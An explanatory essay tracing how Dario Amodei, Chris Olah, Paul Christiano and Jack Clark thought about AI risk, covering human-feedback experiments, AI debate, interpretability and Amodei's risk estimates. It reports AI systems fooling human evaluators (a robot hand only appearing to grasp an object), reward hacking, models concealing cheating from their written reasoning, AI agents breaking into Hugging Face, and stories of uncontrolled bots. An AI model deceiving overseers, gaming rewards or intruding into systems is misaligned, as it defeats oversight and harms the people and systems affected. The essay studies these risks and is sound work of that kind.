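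Christiano and colleagues tried seven Atari games with 5,500 human choices each, which took roughly five hours of a contractor's time, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the program trained on people's choices played better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People had to judge less than 1% of what the programs did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

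The method could also go wrong in ways Amodei had described in 2016. In one test, the researchers gathered simulated judgements only at the start of training. The program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. Gathering judgements throughout training prevents this, because people can mark down strange behaviour when it appears. This did not help with a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

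The robot hand failure matters more than the Pong one because it came from an error in human judgement, which the whole method depends on. The white lines fixed the problem for only one task. Amodei told Wiblin the work was "one little bit of progress" and named AI systems that trick people among the problems it left unsolved. He also told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017).

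### From games to language

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). All eight authors worked at OpenAI, and two of them, Brown and Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Contractors read four possible continuations of a text and chose the best. With 5,000 such choices, the researchers trained one model to write cheerfully and another to write vividly. Judges preferred the cheerful model's writing to the original model's 88% of the time, and the vivid model's 86% of the time.

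The researchers had to stop the model from drifting into nonsense that the reward model rated highly. Without a constraint, a model trained to write positive text wrote "easily easily easily". They therefore trained the model on R = r − β·log(π/ρ), where r is the predicted human rating of a text, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and original models, respectively, give to that text. With β at 0.1, a text that has become eight times as likely loses about 0.2 from its rating.

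Someone reorganising the code then accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, r, so the model sought the lowest ratings. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the penalty, and the writing stayed fluent. The contractors had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a version of the cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any contractor stop the run. The only harm was some offensive text, but a program that learns what people value also learns what they most dislike, and one wrong sign can make it pursue that.

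Summarising was harder. After 60,000 choices by contractors, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Contractors preferred its summaries to ones people had written, by 96% to 4% for the Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the source slightly better still. The model had learned what the contractors rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers also suspected that some contractors were just checking for copied sentences, because that is quick.

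Judging is harder still when the question is beyond the judge's ability. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue before a person, who rewards the one that gives the most true and useful information. All three worked at OpenAI, but only Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one system gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Its count must also be wrong for either the lower or the upper half of that range, so its opponent points to the faulty half. After about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. In a small experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is weak evidence about human judges,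 who can be charmed or bored in ways a program can't. The theory also had a gap, because the honest side might need an exponential number of steps to make its case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras noted this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and designed rules that require far fewer steps. Researchers were still studying debate in 2026, when the Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

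### Looking inside the network

People who judge clips, summaries or debates see only what a system produces, and Olah wanted them to see how it produces it. Amodei agreed that this was urgent, because a system can do "the right thing for the wrong reasons" and then do the wrong thing in another situation. But he told Wiblin that he did not know how researchers would use such an understanding. Even if each unit in a network makes sense, there are too many for anyone to read about, and he did not know whether it was possible to turn all that detail into a way of correcting bad behaviour.

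*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which Olah wrote with Satyanarayan and colleagues while he was still at Google Brain, proposed that people give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions themselves. In a network that labels photographs, they found units that respond to floppy ears and traced how these lead to the label "Labrador retriever". Feedback on this process could help with problems such as discrimination, which may be spread so thinly through a system's behaviour that nobody can spot it in individual results. They also warned that if training rewards a network for looking right in the researchers' display of its workings, the display may become misleading.

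The fullest account of Olah's reasoning is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published in November 2019, when Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team. Hubinger wrote it after long discussions with Olah and warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah commented on the post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

Of these uses, Olah ranked auditing highest. Before releasing a system, its developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous they would discard it and train another. This partly answers Amodei, since developers would know what to do after a failed audit. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to find the change without looking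 at the network's mistakes. The game is a fair test of the tools, but only for faults that the AI isn't concealing. Hubinger noted that audits help as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the auditors.

Olah's second hope was that engineers who understood why networks worked would design them deliberately, instead of trying things until a score went up. He compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has seen only such bridges may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. His third hope was that people could give a network feedback on how it reaches its answers. The last use, which he considered the least likely, was "microscope AI", in which people train a network to predict, read what it has learned about the world, and take all the actions themselves. He thought AI systems that act for themselves would probably outcompete it.

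Olah was more optimistic than Amodei and most other safety researchers about handling the amount of detail in a network. He imagined turning a network back into readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He also expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because the muddled concepts of weak networks would give way to clearer ones. He expected the concepts to become alien and harder to follow beyond human level. He based this forecast on his experience with image networks, all of which were far below human level in general ability.

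*Zoom In* (2020), which Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues wrote while all six were at OpenAI, presents evidence for three claims that they called speculative: networks are built from understandable features, the connections between features form readable "circuits", and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their best example was a group of units that detect curves. They worked out how these units operate, built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and found that it behaved much like the original. This is the kind of test Amodei had asked for. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, so a wrong prediction shows that they did not understand it.

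The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal, and the first claim had exceptions. One unit responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues called such units a major challenge, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to untangle 25 relationships in that one connection. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, doubted that anyone could scale up a method of inspecting weights and neurons by hand. He added that people had learned much from watching strong Go programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing new about Go from looking inside them.

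### Did safety research speed up AI?

In *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?*, Shekhar describes the 2017 paper on the human-feedback method as the origin of the technique behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's mass-market chatbot. Critics could therefore object that work its authors presented as safety research had made AI models more capable and easier to sell, and so had helped speed up the race it was meant to make safer.

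The researchers acknowledged that their safety work could also make AI more capable. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning from human feedback mattered for both capability and safety. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that his work might accelerate progress "a little bit", but that this was "probably a minor effect". That now looks like an underestimate. A model that does what its users ask is both safer and more useful, so developers could hardly have had one benefit without the other. In the researchers' defence, another group used human ratings to train a summarising program in the same year, which suggests that the technique would have arrived without OpenAI, though perhaps more slowly.

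Human feedback has not solved the problem that the robot hand exposed, so the objection still matters. That failure prompted Christiano's warning in November 2026.

Olah faced the same objection about interpretability. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that interpretability would probably speed up AI, but only if deliberate design worked better than trial and error, and then the field would also understand what it was building. Olah expected the safety benefits to come first, and wrote under Hubinger's post that he would be more cautious if he saw the work already speeding up AI. He continued the research at Anthropic. The need for it has grown because models that cheat often don't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, as the AI Security Institute found.

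## How likely and how near did Dario Amodei say an AI catastrophe was?

In a July 2017 interview with Wiblin, Dario Amodei said he thought an AI catastrophe was possible but not the most likely outcome, and he gave no date for it. He had joined OpenAI a year earlier and would co-found Anthropic more than three years later. Unlike a co-authored paper, the interview gives his views alone, but he was answering questions in conversation, and the one number he offered was rough.

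### A risk worth a fire alarm

Amodei said that AGI would "definitely" happen eventually, and that making it reliable would be a big challenge at the very least. He compared the challenge to making self-driving cars safe. Engineers had been building cars that were 99.9% safe for almost a decade, but he thought people needed 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000. An AGI would act in a much wider range of situations than a car, and if it failed, it might do a lot of harm quickly.

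Amodei imagined harms of varying size. An AGI might run the stock market before it had learned how, and the damage could take a long time to undo. The most extreme harm was the one Bostrom feared, that an AGI could destroy humanity. Amodei saw no reason in principle why this couldn't happen if the system was powerful enough and people had handled safety badly enough. He called it a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and said people should take it seriously.

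Amodei knew that people at MIRI were more pessimistic. By his account, they thought disaster was the default outcome, or likely, or almost unavoidable without solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. "I don't generally agree with any of those things," he told Wiblin. These claims are distinct, since disaster could be the default if nobody works on safety and still be unlikely because people will. Amodei answered them together, so his reply shows that he was less pessimistic than MIRI but not by how much. He also thought there was a substantial probability that the gloomy analyses were based on a misunderstanding of the safety problem.

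Wiblin asked whether people might be exaggerating the risks. Amodei replied that there was maybe a more than 50% chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as AGI came closer. He suggested that an AGI's tasks, such as scanning brains, might be separable from questions about human values, which would leave little room for confusion. Alternatively, safety might be a corner of machine learning that looked hard only because few people had tried it. He said that things turning out "totally fine" might even be the most likely result.

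This figure was Amodei's estimate of the chance that researchers would find out how to make AGI safe. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because if researchers don't find out, the result could still be anything from a minor accident to extinction. Suppose the chance that they do is 60%. If a quarter of the remaining cases end in catastrophe, the risk from those cases is 10%. If five-eighths of them do, it is 25%. What Amodei said in 2017 is compatible with both numbers, and with much smaller ones.

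Amodei would not have called the risk overblown even if everything turned out fine. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is the right thing to do even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. The comparison is persuasive because fire alarms are cheap. In 2017 he was defending the work of three or four people at OpenAI, and even a small chance of disaster would justify that. The comparison is less helpful for deciding on a drastic precaution, such as delaying the technology, because that decision depends heavily on how large the risk is.

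### Safe AGI in the wrong hands

Amodei also worried that people might deliberately use a safe AGI for the wrong ends. He mentioned a disturbed individual, and an organisation or nation state whose views were "not aligned with humanity". Better technical safety does not remove this danger and may even increase it, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to a bad owner. He gave no odds for misuse, and his "more than 50%" does not cover it, so he gave Wiblin no overall figure for the chance that AI would go badly.

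Amodei suggested that developers could reduce the danger by consulting an AGI before using it for anything else. They would ask it to analyse the situation they had put humanity in by building it, and to advise them on what to do. He described this as partly a technical question and partly a matter of policy, since someone would have to create the conditions in which developers could do it. The plan works only if developers are able to wait while they ask. They must also be able to trust the answer, so they would need to have solved much of the safety problem already.

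In 2017 Amodei hoped that AI laboratories and governments would cooperate. By 2026 he described misuse more as a contest. In *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a television profile presented by Emily Chang, he said that AI models would become very dangerous at some point and that "the bad guys" would have them too, so the "good guys" would need an even better model.

### No year for AGI

In the 2016 conversation that Conn published, Amodei stressed that researchers were "nowhere near" building systems with the full range of human behaviour. He also said that AI was advancing very quickly and that people might eventually face Bostrom's extreme scenarios.

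A year later he gave Wiblin no year or decade for AGI, and no odds that it would arrive by a particular date. He said "we're relatively early in the game" and called the policy questions AGI would raise "distant problems". He wanted to continue his research until AGI arrived, "whenever that is". This suggests he thought it could come during his career, but it isn't a forecast. That November he discussed more technical matters, such as robustness and alignment, in the TWIML AI podcast episode *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

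He was also unsure how quickly AGI would change the world once it existed. He asked Wiblin to imagine that someone built an AGI tomorrow and made 100,000 copies, since it was software. Within days they might scan everyone's brain into software and extend life indefinitely, or they might just be "more humans to talk to".

Amodei, who had trained in biophysics, could argue that progress with advanced AI would be slow or fast. Scientists had already made many of the easier discoveries, biology might be too complicated for intelligence alone to solve quickly, and experiments take time because cells and bodies react at their own speed. But a few people, such as Einstein, had got far ahead of everyone else, and nobody knew how much further a machine could go. Machines might also speed up the experiments. When Wiblin suggested that economic data would arrive too slowly for even a brilliant AI to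 understand recessions, Amodei replied that it might be able to design a better economy instead. He guessed that machines could make things happen "pretty fast", but he did not think anyone knew what they were talking about on this question.

This uncertainty affects the risk as well as the benefits. If AGI sped up science only a little, people would have more time to notice and correct its mistakes.

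### Would it be better to have AGI sooner or later?

Amodei told Wiblin that he thought of his work as broadening AI research to pay more attention to people. He said he did not think of it as slowing AI down, or at least was not trying to do that.

Amodei was less sure whether faster progress was good. He said more time would always help with safety, although researchers might only be able to solve some of the hardest problems in the last years before AGI. But he also said something bad could happen to the world in the meantime. A couple of years earlier, he had often argued that it would be good to build AGI while world politics was relatively peaceful. By 2017 he was starting to doubt that it still was. North Korea was developing intercontinental missiles, and he had been unhappy about a year of political instability in the West.

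Amodei wanted AGI to arrive in a stable world with intelligent, reasonable leaders, but he no longer knew whether that meant soon or much later. If the instability was temporary, the world would recover in a few years and waiting would do no harm. If it was the start of a decline, a long wait might mean AGI arrived under worse leaders.

He also thought he had little control over the timing, which depended on the whole field, so he preferred to work on safety and cooperation between laboratories. This view was reasonable for a safety researcher in 2017, but it soon became less convincing. He went on to lead the OpenAI team that created GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Ezra Klein's introduction to a 2024 interview, reposted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*.

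### The later odds

Amodei became more specific about the odds after he left OpenAI. In July 2023 he warned that AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, 2023). That year he put his "p(doom)", Silicon Valley's shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster, at 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he told a conference that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", though he said he hated the term p(doom) (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He put the chance that they would go "really, really well" at 75% (TechRadar, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*).

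Amodei seems to have become much more worried after 2017, since a 25% chance is far too large to call a tail risk, though he may have been estimating the chance of something different. In 2017 he applied "tail risk" to the destruction of humanity, while "really, really badly" could also cover a dictatorship or a terrible war. Two writers in the same week of September 2026 understood his 10–25% differently. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, used it as an example of the odds that AI would exterminate humankind. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, took it to be the chance of "something bad happening".

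Amodei has since objected to treating the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled that when he began working on AI's risks, some people thought building AI carried a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He wrote that he had thought this was fundamentally wrong because people's actions could change the risk. His 2017 interview supports this memory, since he told Wiblin that people could reduce the risk and that working on it gave him "a huge amount of leverage". The interview offers less support for his recollection that he was haunted by whether to work in AI at all.

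His 25% makes more sense if it includes how he expects companies and governments to behave. In the November essay he wrote that they could make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

### The later dates

By 2024 Amodei was talking about years instead of an indefinite future. Klein said in his introduction that Amodei expected the kinds of AI that people knew from science fiction in two to five years. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that he was among the people most confident of fast progress. He said steady doubling misleads people because something that doubles every six months is only a sixteenth of its final size two years before the end.

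Amodei told Kantrowitz there was a 20% or 25% chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years, and that people would laugh at his warnings if they did. Fourteen months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

Amodei also told Kantrowitz that "AGI" and "superintelligence" were meaningless terms that he never used in public, and that he had been consistent about this over the years. But in 2017 he told Wiblin that he preferred to talk about AGI. He now uses "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) defines much more precisely than he defined AGI in 2017. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would work on a task by itself for days or weeks. Its owners could run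 millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

These copies resemble the 100,000 AGIs Amodei asked Wiblin to imagine, but he had become more definite about what they could do. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. That is much slower than the most dramatic possibility he described in 2017, but much faster than ordinary research with a mild speedup.

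After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Amodei wrote in the September essay that a more capable group with similarly bad aims might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had in mind a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would be a much smaller disaster than the extinction he had discussed with Wiblin.

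### "We must slow the pace"

Amodei's view of slowing down changed the most. In January 2026 he still thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stronger government action might become necessary, but only with better evidence of an imminent, concrete danger. In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make AI more capable. His reasons were the acceleration since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face. He told CBS News that the speed of progress was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

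In the September essay, he defended his rejection of earlier calls for a pause. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, researchers could learn so much from the models they had that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles his 2017 suggestion that some problems might have to wait until AGI was near.

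The argument explains why time is more useful now, but time could still have been useful in 2023, because governments could have used it to prepare. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself complained that AI was moving much faster than political institutions, which he compared to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in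 research to make future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay he had said would make a real difference, and it applies only to Anthropic.

### Too relaxed, or too alarmed?

People who share MIRI's pessimism still think Amodei underestimates the danger. In January 2026 he said their argument depended on a hidden assumption that a powerful AI would pursue a single narrow goal. Critics replied that they had argued carefully for this conclusion, not assumed it. The dispute is hard to settle by testing current models, because the pessimists are predicting what much more capable systems will do.

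Some of his former and current colleagues are at least as worried as he is. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at a "coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, which is twice Amodei's 25%. According to Wright, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Hubinger said this after a colleague resigned over similar concerns.

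Others have objected that Amodei's actions do not match his risk estimates. TechRadar found him oddly unconcerned for someone who had just given a one-in-four chance of disaster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf did not want Amodei, or the AI industry, to decide how fast AI should develop.

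The opposite complaint is that Amodei exaggerates the danger because it is good for business. In 2025 the chip maker Nvidia accused him of lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that he had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that the transparency rules he wanted would apply to Anthropic too. Both companies had a stake in the argument, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Anthropic wanted limits on exporting them. When Chang raised the charge of "doom marketing" in *Inside Anthropic*, mainly about his warnings of job losses, Amodei replied that the accusation was itself cheap marketing.

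His 2017 interview is evidence against the simplest version of this charge. He was already warning that AI could destroy humanity when he worked for a nonprofit that depended on donations, and he told Wiblin that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. But he gave his most alarming numbers and dates after he began running a company, so business may still have influenced them.

Ronacher, a programmer, accepted most of the facts in Amodei's September essay but strongly opposed its conclusion. He thought that people could still switch off AI agents once they found them, and that agents were nowhere near copying themselves to other machines to survive. He was more worried about what AI does to the people who use it. He conceded that OpenAI and Anthropic operate on such a scale that they can miss what their own systems are doing, which makes a runaway agent harder to find.

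Wright dismissed all such probabilities as "vibes masquerading as science". Amodei indeed has no established method for arriving at 25%, and one outcome cannot show whether the number was right. His botnet warning is easier to test. Its window of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027, and researchers can measure in controlled tests whether AI agents have the skills to take over and hold large numbers of computers.

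## What did Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI tell its readers about risk?

While Amodei discussed the dangers of AGI in occasional interviews, Jack Clark wrote about AI almost every week in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He warned readers mainly about surveillance, faked media, job losses, military drones and the growing cost of computing. He wrote about catastrophe much less often, and he imagined machines beyond human control mostly in short stories.

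### Papers, comments and a story

*Import AI* began on 1 August 2016 with an issue whose title listed machine-learning bias as one of its subjects (Clark, 2016). The early issues consist of short items on research papers, companies and government plans, with many jokes. By 2019 the items were longer. Clark explained what a team had built, how they had tested it and what they found, then gave his opinion under the heading "Why this matters".

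Clark did not use that heading at first. In *Import AI Newsletter 39* (April 2017), his opinions follow the news without a break, and in issue 49, a few months later, he introduced an opinion with "but what does it mean?" By February 2019 most items had the heading. The later issues are easier to use as evidence because the heading separates Clark's views from those of the researchers he was writing about.

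Clark added fiction in issue 17 (21 November 2016), after readers voted for something "crazy&weird". The first story describes an unlit Chinese factory where AI invents new products and tests them on shoppers. From issue 22 (26 December) he called the stories "Tech Tales", and by 2019 he followed each one with a list of what had inspired it.

More than ten thousand people were reading the newsletter by April 2018. Its current audience is less certain. Prometheus Root's *Jack Clark* gives about 70,000 subscribers, while Frontier Voices' *Jack Clark*, an AI-generated profile, gives more than 114,000. Clark gives no figure on the newsletter's page, where he writes that he wants to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people.

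### What someone else might do with it

Clark usually based his warnings on technology that already worked. In issue 15 (7 November 2016), he described LipNet, a program from Oxford and DeepMind that read lips with about 93% accuracy, better than human experts. He pointed out that it could only handle simple sentences with a very small vocabulary. But he thought somebody was bound to build a version for everyday speech, and that people with secrets would then wear masks to hide their lips from cameras.

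Three weeks later, in issue 18, he wrote about a new British law that made internet providers keep a record, for up to a year, of the websites everyone visited. He expected the government to use AI to sort people into groups by their habits, and called the possible uses "vast and disquieting". In issue 21 (19 December), Clark described DeepGlint, a Chinese start-up whose software could follow more than 40 people at once and pick out anyone who ran, lingered or stood "abnormally close" to someone else.

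By 2019 Clark wanted researchers to think about how their work might be used for surveillance. In *Import AI 140* (1 April 2019), he described CityFlow, a collection of video from 40 cameras at ten intersections in an American city. Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia and two universities had released it to help others write software that tracks cars, which they said would improve traffic and transit. Clark agreed, but he expected police and intelligence agencies to use the software too, and he wished the paper had discussed this. He returned to the subject that summer in *Import AI 150*, whose title included a question about how good AI surveillance was getting.

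Clark worried about faked media from the start. In issue 4 (22 August 2016), under the heading "Don't believe what you see", he described software that put one person's facial expressions onto another's face in a video, and predicted new forms of propaganda. Three weeks later, in issue 7, he wrote that propagandists could eventually use a DeepMind speech-generating program to fake a recording of a world leader declaring war. The program cost too much to run at the time, because it had to process 16,000 data points for every second of sound, but he expected better hardware to bring the cost down.

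In issue 21, Clark bet that fake images would be as big a problem as fake written news by December 2017, and that fake video would follow. In issue 133 (11 February 2019), he discussed US senator Ben Sasse's proposed law against malicious deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of real people. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, or ten if the fake could be expected to affect politics or lead to violence. Clark thought it sensible to punish people who misused the technology, and was relieved that the bill left basic research alone. His position was reasonable, but it also suited his employer, OpenAI, which announced GPT-2 three days later.

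Clark was less confident about technical defences. In issue 134 (18 February 2019), he reported that Google was releasing thousands of phrases in 68 artificial voices so that researchers could practise detecting fake speech. He approved, but doubted that the competition between better detectors and better fakes would ever stabilise, which would mean that any detector works only for a while.

Clark wrote about military AI in a more neutral tone. In issue 15, he relayed a Financial Times report that the US military considered AI and robotics as important as nuclear weapons had been. In issue 23 (2 January 2017), he noted that the US Marine Corps was buying 286 hand-held surveillance drones, and wished somebody would track how complex drone software was becoming. Issue 140 covers a British grant for swarms of drones that could deliver medical help or cause "confusion and deception". He wondered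 whether larger grants would follow but did not object. Clark identified the underlying difficulty in *Import AI 151* (2019), where he called drones an "omni-use platform". Researchers in Maryland and Zurich had taught one to dodge thrown objects, and the same skill would help a drone deliver a parcel or survive an attack.

Clark also treated AI as a contest between countries. In issue 52 (2017), he described the Go victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo program as a "Sputnik moment" for China, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. He contrasted China's newly announced plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 with American cuts to science funding.

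### How often did he mention catastrophe?

The ten issues from 12 December 2016 to 13 February 2017 give an idea of Clark's priorities. At least five of them report on jobs that automation had destroyed or threatened. Only one, issue 29, discusses whether AI could endanger humanity as a whole.

In that issue Clark set out a disagreement among well-known researchers. Stuart Russell feared the world would not take safety research seriously until there was an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Andrew Ng complained of an "evil AI hype circle", in which fear attracted money for research that spread more fear. He thought job losses were the more serious problem. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, thought people clever enough to build a superhuman machine would not be stupid enough to give it unlimited power.

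Clark did not say which of them was right about the danger. He worried that fear of the subject led people to ignore the research itself, such as work on stopping cleaning robots from committing "acts of vandalism" to get a tidy home. He thought this research would make ordinary AI systems more reliable, and he told readers to study the subject and decide for themselves. Amodei and Olah had made a similar argument in 2016, and Clark probably took the robot example from their paper.

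Clark was more willing to explain how a system might get out of control on a small scale. In issue 22, he introduced OpenAI's boat-racing example with an imaginary argument between an astronaut and the computer HAL about how to clean a room. In issue 24 (9 January 2017), he passed on a comparison someone had suggested to him, in which AI researchers are like the people who write tax laws and AI systems are like the multinational companies that look for ways around them. An AI system might "break out" of its designers' limits to earn more reward, just as a company might use elaborate legal manoeuvres to earn more for its shareholders.

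The comparison explains reward hacking well to someone who has never trained a program. The company avoids tax because doing so pays better, even if it understands the law and wishes no one harm. But the comparison may reassure people too much. Legislators can usually close a loophole after they discover it, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared a system that would not let its designers correct it.

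In early 2019, most of the coverage of long-term risks in *Import AI* came from Matthew van der Merwe, who wrote a section on AI policy that Clark lightly edited. In issue 133, van der Merwe summarised an argument that near-term and long-term concerns overlap. Amodei had made a similar point to Wiblin in 2017.

In issue 134, van der Merwe described what researchers called structural risk, meaning danger that comes from neither accidents nor misuse. Europe's railways may have made the First World War more likely and larger because they could move armies quickly, although the trains worked properly and nobody misused them. AI could similarly make nuclear war more likely if it threatened a country's ability to retaliate, because that country might then decide to strike first.

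### A detective looks for a machine

Clark used his stories to describe dangers that he could not yet illustrate with a research paper. The story in issue 28 (6 February 2017) is set in Ankara in 2023, the year before an election. Automated accounts have learned from millions of online conversations how to win people's trust. An investigator who hunts them has trouble finding the humans in charge and wonders whether some of the accounts have "stopped taking orders from people".

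"Red Square AI", in issue 136 (4 March 2019), is about a more powerful system. The narrator is "a detective of sorts" who searches the internet for signs of unusual activity and is investigating a country for unnamed clients. The story does not name the country, but the title suggests Russia. Mathematical theorems are being proved faster than before, and previously obscure authors are publishing remarkable results. National security centres are also recording more break-ins to systems that experts had thought secure, and more attacks through unknown software flaws. The detective has to work out whether whoever, or whatever, is proving the theorems is also behind the attacks.

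The detective feels that writing the report is like "describing a fragment of a UFO". At night the detective dreams of something large and blurred, spread across millions of machines. It releases its mathematical discoveries through human intermediaries while it tests a nation's most secure computers. At the end of the story, the detective can't tell whether the thing is moving like a dog running in its sleep or is waking up.

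The detective never finds out whether a government is using the system as a weapon or the system is acting for itself. The first would be misuse and the second a loss of control, but they would look the same from outside. The story's most practical warning is that the public might learn of a powerful AI only from its side effects, some time after its owners had switched it on. Clark had a professional interest in this problem, since he helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that measures progress in AI.

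Because he was writing fiction, Clark could describe such a system without saying how likely it was or when it might arrive, so the story is weak evidence of what he expected. Amodei later presented a similar idea as a forecast in his botnet warning of September 2026.

### A newsletter by OpenAI's communications director

Clark wrote *Import AI* himself, apart from a few guest contributions, so it shows his own views better than a paper with 26 authors does. But from issue 4 onwards he was an OpenAI employee or about to become one. In that issue, he told readers that he would soon be its strategy and communications director, a job he summed up as "explaining AI to the world", and that he would continue the newsletter in his spare time.

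He was open about the connection after that. He put most news from OpenAI in a separate section, and he wrote "we" when he mentioned its research elsewhere. In issue 62 (2017), for example, he wrote in an item about human feedback that "we've collaborated with DeepMind" on the method.

Clark occasionally criticised OpenAI, but mildly. In issue 17, he worried that companies were hiring so many professors that there might soon be too few left to train students. He added that "OpenAI is guilty of this as well", because Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley was spending most of his time there. Google, Facebook and Amazon were doing the same, so the admission was not very damaging.

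Clark also printed objections to his opinions. In issue 17 he attacked a paper that claimed to predict from photographs of faces whether people were criminals, and compared it to phrenology, the old pseudoscience of judging character from the skull. In issue 18 he reported that several readers had replied that the experiment might be worth doing, and answered that the researchers should have written much more about its ethics.

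Clark was much less forthcoming about GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. Four days later, in issue 134, he repeated the announcement's opening sentence almost word for word. He mentioned a "robust discussion" about how researchers should publish such work, but did not say that OpenAI was withholding the full model for fear of misuse or explain why other researchers objected. He added that several days of arguing on Twitter had made him more sympathetic to people who find the site bad for their mental health.

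The omission was odd because Clark had been warning about AI propaganda since 2016. He linked to OpenAI's reasons but did not summarize them critically, as he did other laboratories' work. In issue 137 (11 March 2019), he called the balance between letting others reproduce research and preventing harm "one of the main challenges of current AI research", but did not mention that OpenAI, his employer, had just had to strike that balance. He wrote about the decision again in a 2024 essay.

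The newsletter is good evidence of Clark's early concerns about surveillance and faked media, because each issue has a date and he could not revise his opinion after seeing what happened. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's decisions, which he was paid to explain.

### Right about computing, wrong about writing

Clark saw early that the cost of computing would limit who could build advanced AI. In issue 10 (3 October 2016), he quoted Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, who pointed out that £20,000 would buy three machines for AI research, while companies typically used hundreds or thousands in an experiment. Google had just released large datasets for anyone to use, but Clark warned that free data would not be enough for researchers who could not afford the machines to process it.

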